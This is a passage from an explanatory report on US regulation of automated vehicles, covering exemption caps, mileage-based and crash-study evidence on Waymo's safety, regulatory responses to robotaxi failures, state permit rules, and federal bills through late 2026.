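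If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab breaks the standards, Tesla could still apply for an exemption, as Zoox did. Until July 2026, a commercial exemption could cover only vehicles built after it took effect. NHTSA has since issued a rule that lets exemptions also cover vehicles built earlier, so the Cybercabs already on the road could qualify.

### Whether the cap is worth keeping

The cap limits the damage if NHTSA makes a mistake. The agency grants exemptions largely on the maker's own evidence, before many of the vehicles have been in traffic. If a braking system fails in a way nobody foresaw, 2,500 vehicles will hurt fewer people than 100,000, and the maker can take them off the road faster. A low cap also means that a company that wants to mass-produce its design has to persuade NHTSA to amend the standard for everyone, rather than obtain what amounts to a private change in the law.

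But if the main danger is bad driving, the cap restricts the wrong thing. A fault in Waymo's software could affect far more vehicles than a fault in Zoox's, yet federal law limits only Zoox's fleet, because Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals. NHTSA's conditions on weather, reporting and emergency shutdown control the risks of driving much more closely than a limit on the number of vehicles does.

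The cap also makes unusual designs expensive. Suppose a company spends $500 million to design a vehicle and equip a factory. That comes to $100,000 per vehicle if the company builds the 5,000 that a two-year exemption allows, but $2,500 per vehicle if it builds 200,000. The exemption might be renewed or the standards permanently changed, but investors must commit their money before they know whether either will happen. The cap therefore affects companies long before they build 2,500 vehicles, so the small size of exempt fleets does not prove that it is harmless.

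Up to 2026, slow and unpredictable decisions on exemptions probably did more harm than the cap of 2,500 vehicles. Nuro never needed its full allowance, and General Motors never received an exemption. The cap will become a serious constraint if Zoox's factory approaches its planned output before NHTSA finishes changing the standards.

Congress could keep the protection and still allow growth by linking the number of vehicles to their safety record. The 2017 bills would have raised the cap as time passed. But under NHTSA's demonstration exemption, Zoox could exceed 50 vehicles only after reporting on a month of driving and discussing the results with the agency. A commercial exemption could work the same way at a larger scale, and NHTSA could refuse the next increase if the vehicles performed badly.

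## Showing that an automated vehicle is safe enough

When Zoox applied for its exemption, NHTSA could compare the vehicle's brakes with a federal standard, but it had no standard for how well the vehicle should drive. A company has to decide for itself when its system is ready, without knowing what evidence would satisfy a regulator or a jury after a crash.

Fagnant and Kockelman pointed to this gap in 2013, and there is still "no uniform approach" to assessing these vehicles' safety, according to an entry for a planned NHTSA rule in the Office of Management and Budget's public list. Companies want to know what they have to prove. Safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A clear standard could help both companies and safety groups if someone can work out what it should measure.

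### How many miles would be enough

The most obvious evidence is a driving record. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how long that record would have to be.

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. Suppose that an automated fleet is exactly this dangerous. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ, which shrinks as the fleet drives farther. Once that chance has fallen to 5% and still nobody has died, the company can say with 95% confidence that its fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers. The distance required is

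−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109 = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 vehicles, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

This is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record and shows only that the death rate is below a limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same test fleet.

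Less severe crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so a company can judge sooner how often its vehicles have them. Human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death. The table applies Kalra and Paddock's two formulas to the rates they used for human drivers.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none | Miles needed to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
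| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe before release by test driving alone. A company can accumulate hundreds of millions of miles only by putting vehicles into service, but the evidence from those miles was supposed to inform the decision to do so. They recommended new ways of testing, and regulations that could change with the technology.

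Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It must have passed 275 million in July, since its California cars alone drive about 11 million miles a month.

But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. At least one person has died in a crash involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the death counts in this comparison because the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault. Kalra and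 Paddock's method requires about 435 million miles if there has been one death and about 578 million if there have been two. If its cars elsewhere drive as much as those in California, Waymo will reach 435 million miles early in 2027.

Even then, the result would be an average over every version of the software since the service began, and an update can make a system better or worse. The human figure also covers all American roads and vehicles, including rural highways and motorcycles, while Waymo has driven mainly on city streets.

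Waymo's competitors are much further from showing that their vehicles are safe enough. In September 2026, Tesla had just passed one million unsupervised miles, too few to meet the lowest figure in the table even with no crashes.

### What the crash studies found

Waymo's own analysis compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties. It excludes freeways from the human figures and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It includes crashes no matter who caused them. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

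| Crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

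A company's study of its own product invites suspicion, though Waymo publishes the underlying data and has used the same methods in peer-reviewed papers. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, published an outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. It compared these with crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places.

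Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a reliable comparison.

The two studies' injury results are almost identical. The studies aren't fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's own mileage data and crash reports. But a company would find it hard to hide many crashes that sent someone to a hospital, and the difference in injury rates between Waymo's vehicles and human drivers is too large to be chance. Waymo's vehicles very probably hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets.

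*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes vehicles have, which requires no mileage data and so can include every company. Jang used a language model to sort crash reports by type, then compared the mix for driverless vehicles with the mix for human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. In rear-end collisions, the driverless vehicle was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front.

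This fits Waymo's own results, in which rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement. An automated vehicle can avoid hitting others more easily than it can stop them from hitting it. It may also cause some of these collisions by braking more abruptly than people expect, although Jang's data showed no sign of that.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that many driverless cars have nobody aboard to be hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless vehicles in crashes were empty. In the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human-driven ones. Leaving out the empty vehicles raised the driverless figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied, yet its airbag crashes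 are down by 82% too. This is good evidence that the improvement is real, but empty cars probably still make the injury figures look somewhat better.

The empty miles raise another difficulty. Waymo measures crashes per mile driven, but what matters to a city is how many crashes it takes to move people around. In California, Waymo recently drove 1.92 miles for every mile with a passenger. If that ratio applied everywhere, and a private car needed no extra driving for the same trip, Waymo would have about

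0.179 × 1.92 ≈ 0.34

times as many injury crashes for each passenger mile, or 66% fewer instead of 82%. This is still a large improvement.

Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes for its cars would be about 74%. The human figures for serious injuries and airbags aren't adjusted this way, which could understate Waymo's advantage in those categories. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and classifies a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. With only about three serious-injury crashes on record, a few unknown cases could noticeably change the 95% figure.

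It also matters which human drivers an automated vehicle is compared with. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A city deciding whether to welcome robotaxis should use that average, because those drivers are on its streets. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, professional driver needs a different comparison, and Waymo says there is no public data for it.

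All of these studies depend on reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. NHTSA created the order to find defects, and the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox or any other company. The good results therefore apply only to Waymo's vehicles.

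Companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. In 26 cases, the recorded point of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. Jang's language model classified only seven of these cases that way based on the company's written account. The model may have misclassified some cases, but researchers who rely on these accounts risk adopting the company's point of view.

NHTSA changed the order in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report some minor crashes, file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, or report a crash that another company has already reported. Before the change, scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot could count as a crash. NHTSA says most crashes that were reportable before still are, and that it removed types of crash that seldom led to follow-up or in which the automation had probably played little part. The new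 threshold is closer to the one for police reports, which should make comparisons with human drivers easier. Because the threshold changed, researchers can't simply compare totals from before and after June 2025.

NHTSA is drafting a rule to make crash reporting permanent. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Requiring every operator to report its driverless miles would fix the system's biggest weakness at little cost, because the vehicles already record their mileage.

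### Failures that crash rates miss

A vehicle can have an excellent crash record and still make a mistake that would fail a driving test. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo said it had installed corrective software across its fleet by November 17, 2025, and filed a recall the next month. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

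Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so these incidents do not appear in any crash rate. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, because no child is crossing at that moment. The incidents show that a company can wrongly believe it has fixed a dangerous fault. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, so the incidents do not establish that Waymo does so more often.

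Waymo has had similar trouble with construction zones. Earlier in 2026, it recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after some of its cars drove through them at speed. In November, a few months after Waymo resumed those trips, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from the state's freeways. The department said three Waymos had entered closed construction areas near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. It called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

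Waymo filed two more recalls days later (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signaled them to. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, which its published crash comparison could not have revealed because it covers only ordinary streets.

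Emergency scenes are another weak point. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about vehicles that had obstructed emergency crews, warning that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not count as a traffic death. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive other vehicles away.

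When a Waymo ignores a school bus's stop arm, the incident deserves more weight than the same mistake by a human driver, because it is evidence about thousands of cars that run the same software. A regulator can therefore act on a handful of cases without waiting for someone to be hurt.

But taking robotaxis off the road also sends their passengers back to human drivers, who injure more people according to the best evidence. California's order was a reasonable compromise because it barred Waymo from the roads where it had shown a specific weakness and let it keep operating on city streets, where its record is strong.

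### From self-assessment to a driving test

DOT first tried to define adequate evidence in its 2016 policy, which included a 15-point safety assessment. NHTSA asked each company to send it a letter stating whether it met the guidance on each point. The points covered cybersecurity, privacy and ethics, as well as where the system could operate, how it detected and responded to hazards, what it did when something failed, and how the company had tested it. The policy set no standard for passing, so a company could address every point and still not know whether its vehicle was safe enough.

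The same policy raised the possibility of requiring government approval before sale, which would have needed a new law. DOT looked to aviation, where the government approves each new type of aircraft. That takes a lot of expert work. The Federal Aviation Administration spent about 200,000 staff hours on the Boeing 787. Aircraft designs also change slowly after approval, whereas a robotaxi company may update its driving software many times a year. Officials would have to examine each important update or trust the company to decide which ones mattered.

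DOT's 2017 guidance cut the 15 points to 12, leaving out privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. It made clear that companies did not need to submit an assessment or wait for approval. Companies that publish one can choose what to emphasize.

NHTSA returned to the problem in December 2020, when its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* requested comments on a framework that would "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of automated driving. NHTSA did not follow this with a standard for driving performance.

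In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed a voluntary national program called the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). A company that joined would have to let independent assessors examine its safety case and its system for managing safety. It would also have to report regularly to NHTSA and accept conditions on its operations. In return, it could use the program to obtain exemptions from the vehicle standards.

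AV STEP would have produced much better evidence than a company's own promotional material, but a company with conventional cars would have had little reason to join, because it could already operate without an exemption and joining meant more scrutiny. NHTSA has not finalized the program and did not mention it in its July 2026 summary of its work on automated vehicles. Part of the idea survives in Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's call for a voluntary pilot program that could override state laws, along with mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Overriding state laws would give companies a stronger reason to join. Some bills in Congress would go further and require a safety case.

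The current administration's main approach is to test driving ability. On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it would develop performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to become one or more federal safety standards. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a vehicle must be able to do, and write tests for them. In its National Strategy of September 2026, DOT promises the first federal standards for such competency. Fischer regards these standards as a possible step toward formal certification of automated driving systems. DOT also promises to replace the 2017 document with new voluntary guidance on remote operations, software updates, emergency crews and safety management.

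Morrison wants the standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. This would remove the uncertainty that analysts complained about. Some driving skills are well suited to objective tests. For example, testers could put a school bus on a track, extend the stop arm and see whether the car stops. They could do the same with a police officer's hand signals.

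A car may pass a test on a track and still fail on the street. Road crews arrange cones, signs and trucks in many ways, and a company that knows the exact test can train its system for that arrangement. Testers could vary the details without telling the company in advance, but then the company could not be certain of passing. NHTSA will have to give manufacturers less certainty if it wants the test to measure driving ability rather than preparation.

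A safety case can cover more, because the company must explain how it looked for unusual dangers and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo uses one to decide when to release a new version of its system. The United Nations regulation that the United States voted for in June 2026 combines the methods. NHTSA's summary of the draft lists a safety case, a safety management system, requirements for the company's own testing, and monitoring after deployment. However, two experts may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, and an American safety standard must be objective. NHTSA could use tests to set a minimum and require a safety case and regular data through another rule.

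So far, the lack of a standard has not kept automated vehicles off the road. Waymo built its whole fleet without one, and Tesla opened its service without publishing the kind of evidence that Waymo does. Under self-certification, companies decided for themselves whether their vehicles were safe enough. Uncertainty about what counts as proof may have discouraged some investors, and it left companies exposed to sudden action by a state, as happened to Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in November 2026. A competency standard could give companies more protection from such action. It could also become a barrier if NHTSA wrote it around one company's technology or set tests that had little to do with real danger.

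### Whether NHTSA has the people to do it

Each of these remedies requires staff who can judge driving software. DOT recognized this in its 2016 policy, which discussed a network of outside experts and special powers to hire specialists, who can usually earn more in industry. Since then, the number of automated vehicles on the road has grown much faster than the agency's ability to examine them. Federal job cuts in early 2025 also removed several people from NHTSA's small automation safety office.

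NHTSA can still act quickly on particular problems. Following up on crash reports led to seven recalls in about a year, and the agency decided on Zoox's demonstration exemption in 60 days. It has been slower where the work requires new technical judgment. It opened its inquiry into Waymo's school bus fix almost a year after the company said the fix was in place, even though most of the reported incidents had happened during that time.

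The number of experts NHTSA needs will depend on the remedy chosen. Track tests resemble the work NHTSA already does when it buys a car and checks its brakes. Reviewing safety cases requires specialists in software and statistics, though independent assessors could do much of this if the companies paid them and NHTSA checked their work. Approval before sale would need the largest staff, because no vehicle could enter service until officials had finished reviewing it.

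Congress has asked for regular updates on this work since 2024, and NHTSA (2026) is one of them. Morrison aims to finish the competency standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The first step, an advance notice asking the public for ideas, was due in October 2026, but NHTSA had apparently not published it by early December. That leaves about 25 months for the notice, a proposal and a final rule. NHTSA took more than four years to get from its first request for comments to the 2022 rule on crash protection, which mostly adapted existing tests.

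## Different state rules and the attempts at one national law

Until NHTSA finishes a standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive, each state decides whether one may use its roads without a human driver. Fagnant and Kockelman feared in 2013 that a manufacturer would face 50 sets of requirements. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, argues in the committee's *Chairman Cruz* that inconsistent and often conflicting state laws, along with the lack of a clear federal standard, have slowed adoption.

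State rules can differ without conflicting. If one state requires $5 million of insurance and another requires a yearly report, a company can comply with both, though this takes more legal work. Different technical requirements for the driving system would be much worse, because the company would have to maintain several versions or design everything for the strictest state. But state laws mostly cover permits, insurance, crash reports and whether a human must be aboard.

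The differences also matter less to a robotaxi company than to a carmaker. A robotaxi stays in one metropolitan area, so its operator can deal with one state at a time. A family that bought an automated car would expect it to keep driving itself across state lines.

### California, Arizona, Texas and New York

California requires the most permissions of the three states where Waymo has its largest fleets. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a vehicle may drive on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a person at the wheel, testing without one, and public use. It also requires $5 million in insurance or an equivalent bond. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

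Outsiders may protest an application to the CPUC. San Francisco's officials opposed Waymo's application in 2023, but the city had no veto, and the commission approved it by three votes to one. Waymo waited about eight months for the decision, and during that time it could carry people without a driver but could not charge them. In 2024, the commission took about six weeks to approve paid service in Los Angeles.

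California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. In both cases it was responding to something the vehicles had done on the road, so neither action resulted from states having different rules.

Arizona requires much less. Under the governor's 2018 order, a company that wanted to run vehicles with nobody aboard had to state in writing that the vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and would reach a safe stop if the system failed. The legislature put similar terms into law in 2021. Officials do not test the vehicles' driving beforehand, but they can still intervene. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later.

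Texas began with even fewer requirements. Its 2017 law required insurance, a recording device and compliance with traffic law and federal standards, but no permit, and it barred cities from adding rules. A 2025 law requires companies to get authorization from the state motor vehicle department before they operate commercially without a human driver. Companies must certify their own compliance and give emergency crews a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department can suspend or restrict a company whose vehicles endanger the public. The authorization requirement took effect in 2026 and has added some cost, but Waymo and Tesla both kept operating.

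New York has no permit for a driverless service. State law requires a driver to keep at least one hand, or a prosthetic device or aid if the driver has a physical disability, on the steering mechanism whenever the vehicle is moving, according to the New York State Senate's *Control of steering mechanism* (2014). Companies can get an exemption for testing but cannot launch a commercial robotaxi service, as WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026) explains. When the testing program began, the state required a licensed driver in the driver's seat and a $5 million insurance policy, according to Mass Transit's *Governor Cuomo Announces Autonomous Vehicle Testing to Begin in New York State*.

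New York City adds its own testing permit, which costs $5,000 a year, and requires a taxi commission license for any company that carries passengers for hire. NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* shows that Waymo had permission to test eight vehicles in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn until March 31, 2026. In September, Jefferson (2026) reported in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that the permit had expired and that no company may run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

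New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities outside New York City, such as Buffalo and Albany, opt into driverless pilots, for which each company would pay a $1 million fee. The state's largest market would have stayed closed. Hochul withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support, including in the legislature, according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026). Labor unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber had opposed it. Two Bronx lawmakers have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, also credits the mayor and the taxi lobby with keeping Waymo out.

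New York's rules are less strict for cars that need more human help. Tesla has been driving Cybercabs with steering wheels around Manhattan and Brooklyn, with a person in the driver's seat. The city considers this supervised driving and requires no permit, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). The distinction is based on who is responsible for the driving, but it means the city examines a company's testing plan only when the company calls its system autonomous.

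| State | What a company needs for paid driverless rides | Effect on services |
|---|---|---|
| California | Permits from the DMV and the CPUC | Delays from weeks to months, and two major restrictions after failures on the road |
| Arizona | Written assurances and a passenger service permit | Little delay |
| Texas | Insurance and, since 2026, state authorization based on the company's own certification | Added paperwork |
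| New York | No permit available | No service |

Washington, D.C., has also kept its restrictions. A bill on deploying automated vehicles failed in a council committee in November 2026 amid concerns about jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

### Requiring a licensed driver aboard

The National Council on Disability objected in 2015 to laws that would require a licensed driver in a self-driving vehicle. Under such laws, blind people and others who cannot get a license could ride only with someone who could have driven them in an ordinary car, so they would lose much of the independence that self-driving vehicles could give them.

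NHTSA had recommended such a requirement in 2013 for states that allowed public use. It was sensible then because the prototypes needed someone ready to take over. A Level 4 robotaxi does not, so the requirement now keeps passengers out without providing a useful backup. New York's steering law, for example, accommodates a disabled person who can drive with a prosthetic device but does nothing for someone who cannot drive.

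Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York told Jefferson's publication that human drivers sometimes turn away blind riders with service dogs. A robotaxi has no driver to refuse them. States can address the council's objection by removing the license requirement for passengers while keeping it for test drivers.

### Model rules for the states

Fagnant and Kockelman took the national manual on traffic signs as their model for federal guidelines. The manual lets each state keep its own version as long as it substantially conforms to the national one, so drivers can read the signs in other states. States can't ignore the national manual, because federal regulations give them two years to adopt each new edition and the federal government helps pay for their roads.

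DOT's Model State Policy, part of its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, had no such requirement behind it. DOT wanted consistent state laws but did not insist that they be identical. It suggested that each state take these steps:

1. Name one agency to lead its work on automated vehicles, and set up a committee including transportation, police, insurance and disability officials.
2. Review its laws for unnecessary obstacles, such as provisions that assume a human driver.
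3. Require companies to apply before testing, identify their vehicles and test drivers, and show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages.
4. Record on a vehicle's title and registration that it can drive itself.
5. Decide who must carry insurance and who is liable after a crash.

Leaving regulation of the technology's performance to NHTSA would have prevented the most expensive kind of patchwork, but the agency had no standard of its own to offer. California soon proposed requiring companies to submit NHTSA's voluntary safety assessment. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA asked states not to make the assessment mandatory and replaced the model policy with a shorter list of best practices.

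A model policy also cannot help a company in a state that does not want robotaxis. New York could have adopted every administrative step in DOT's policy and still kept its steering rule. Companies therefore asked Congress for preemption, which does not depend on a state's consent.

### The bills of 2017

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first SELF DRIVE Act 54–0 in July 2017, and the full House passed it by voice vote on September 6. The bill would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless their rules were identical to federal standards. States would have kept their authority over licensing, registration, insurance and traffic, as long as their rules did not unreasonably restrict the vehicles' design or performance.

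In return, companies would have had to submit safety assessments and have cybersecurity and privacy plans. The bill also would have raised the exemption cap. It gave NHTSA two years to write the rule on safety assessments, but the preemption would have applied whether or not the agency finished a standard for driving.

The Senate's version, the AV START Act, came from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. The Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote in October 2017. It would have preempted state performance rules on the subjects that companies had to cover in safety evaluation reports, such as system performance and crash protection, even if NHTSA had not yet set its own rules on those subjects.

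The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but otherwise it may need days of debate. Several Democrats objected, and in March 2018 five of them, including Dianne Feinstein of California, wrote that the bill would displace state safety rules indefinitely, even if federal standards never came. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe happened days later and made it harder to argue that companies needed less oversight. The bill lost more support over whether companies could force injured people into private arbitration. The sponsors offered changes that December and tried to attach the bill to year-end spending legislation but failed, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

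Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, tried again in 2020 and 2021 without success, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Latta and Dingell released a new draft in January 2026. Latta introduced it as H.R. 7390 on February 5, and Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) reproduces the text. The bill would require a company to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one. The company would have to explain the system's hardware and software, where the system can operate, how the company looked for hazards, and what results it considered acceptable. It would also have to show that the vehicle can recognize the limits of its operating conditions, respond to pedestrians, emergency crews and school buses, and obey state and local traffic law.

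NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to turn this into a federal safety standard. If it missed the deadline, it would only have to explain the delay to Congress. The standard would require a safety case for each version of the driving system, but the company would give it to NHTSA only if the agency asked. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the bill uses words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", which are hard to reconcile with the legal requirement that safety standards be objective.

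The bill would settle some of the disputes over vehicle design. Vehicles would need a system that lets passengers command them to stop safely and then get out. NHTSA could not require a vehicle with this system to have manual controls that only a human driver would use. NHTSA could also allow limited paid rides in vehicles that a company was still testing, even if the vehicles did not meet the safety standards.

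A national data repository would replace the Standing General Order for automated vehicles. Companies would report serious crashes and, every quarter, how many miles their systems had driven. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. However, the mileage reports would end after five years, and the repository would not cover a vehicle that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. States could no longer demand their own reports of crashes the repository covers. They would get access to the federal data but have to keep companies' confidential information secret.

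The main preemption clause would stop a state from banning, "in whole or in part", the manufacture or sale of an automated vehicle if its maker had developed a safety case. Sidley expects the bill to override many of the existing state rules, but notes that states might still regulate vehicles already in use and revoke a company's license to operate them. As introduced, the bill also preserves state authority over traffic laws, registration, inspections, congestion and insurance.

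These exceptions could leave New York closed to driverless cars. Its requirement to keep a hand on the wheel is a traffic law and does not forbid anyone to sell a car. Waymo could argue that a rule no driverless car can obey amounts to a partial ban on selling one, but a court might disagree. The same uncertainty applies in California, where the CPUC regulates carrying passengers, not selling vehicles. Unless Congress states clearly whether a safety case gives a company the right to operate, companies and states would have to settle the question in court, and the national law would not give investors the certainty its supporters promise.

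The House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade considered the bill on February 10. The majority staff's summary, in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), left out preemption, the part of the bill that divided members most. The subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11 (Bill Sponsor), with every Democrat opposed (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, 2026). Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, Smart Cities Dive reported. She still expected the parties to agree eventually on a national law.

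Democrats have proposed narrower bills. Representative Kim Schrier's Know Before You Drive Act would forbid companies to market driver assistance as if the car could drive itself. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that San Francisco leaders support Representative Kevin Mullin's bill on emergency response, introduced in July. They took their complaints to Washington after robotaxis malfunctioned during a power outage and traffic jammed on July 4, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The city has good reason to seek help from Congress because it cannot veto a permit in its own state.

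### The highway bill and the November elections

The House did not go on to pass a national framework. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, a June 2026 law firm alert by Peters, Fischer and Little, describes a committee vote on a different bill, despite its title. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved that bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), by 62 votes to 2 on May 22.

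H.R. 8870 is a five-year, $580 billion bill to fund roads, bridges and transit. One part would create a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles, such as trucks and buses, in interstate commerce. It would require a safety case for these vehicles and confirm that existing federal preemption of state safety rules for commercial vehicles applies to automated ones. It would not create a general framework for robotaxis or private cars, because the Energy and Commerce Committee is responsible for car safety. That committee approved other vehicle legislation for the highway package but included no major provisions on automated vehicles.

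Supporters hoped to add H.R. 7390 to the package later. In *Hit the Road, Mac*, Farrah (2026), who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, had urged the Senate to use the same highway legislation for a comprehensive national framework. The Senate Commerce Committee was reportedly working on its own bill covering both trucks and passenger vehicles.

The package then stalled. In July, House leaders put off a floor vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*). Congress later moved the deadline for renewing the highway programs from September 30 to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). By November, the full House had neither debated nor voted on H.R. 8870, and fewer than 20 working days remained (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*).

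Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Any bill not enacted by early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Davis wrote that as many as a third of the seats on the House transportation committee may change hands. Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat likely to become its chairman, has nonetheless ruled out starting the highway bill from scratch. Critics want the committee to abandon the bill, partly because they think it would allow a rapid rollout of untested automated vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

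The framework for commercial vehicles therefore has a fair chance of returning in 2027, since members of both parties supported it and Larsen intends to build on the existing bill. H.R. 7390 has worse prospects in its current form, because every Democrat on the subcommittee voted against it and Democrats will now control the full committee. Cruz will also lose his chairmanship in the Senate.

| Bill | State rules it would displace | What companies would have to produce | How far it got |
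|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | Rules on design, construction or performance | Safety assessments, plus security and privacy plans | Passed the House |
| AV START Act, 2017 | Performance rules on subjects covered by safety reports | Safety evaluation reports | Approved by a Senate committee |
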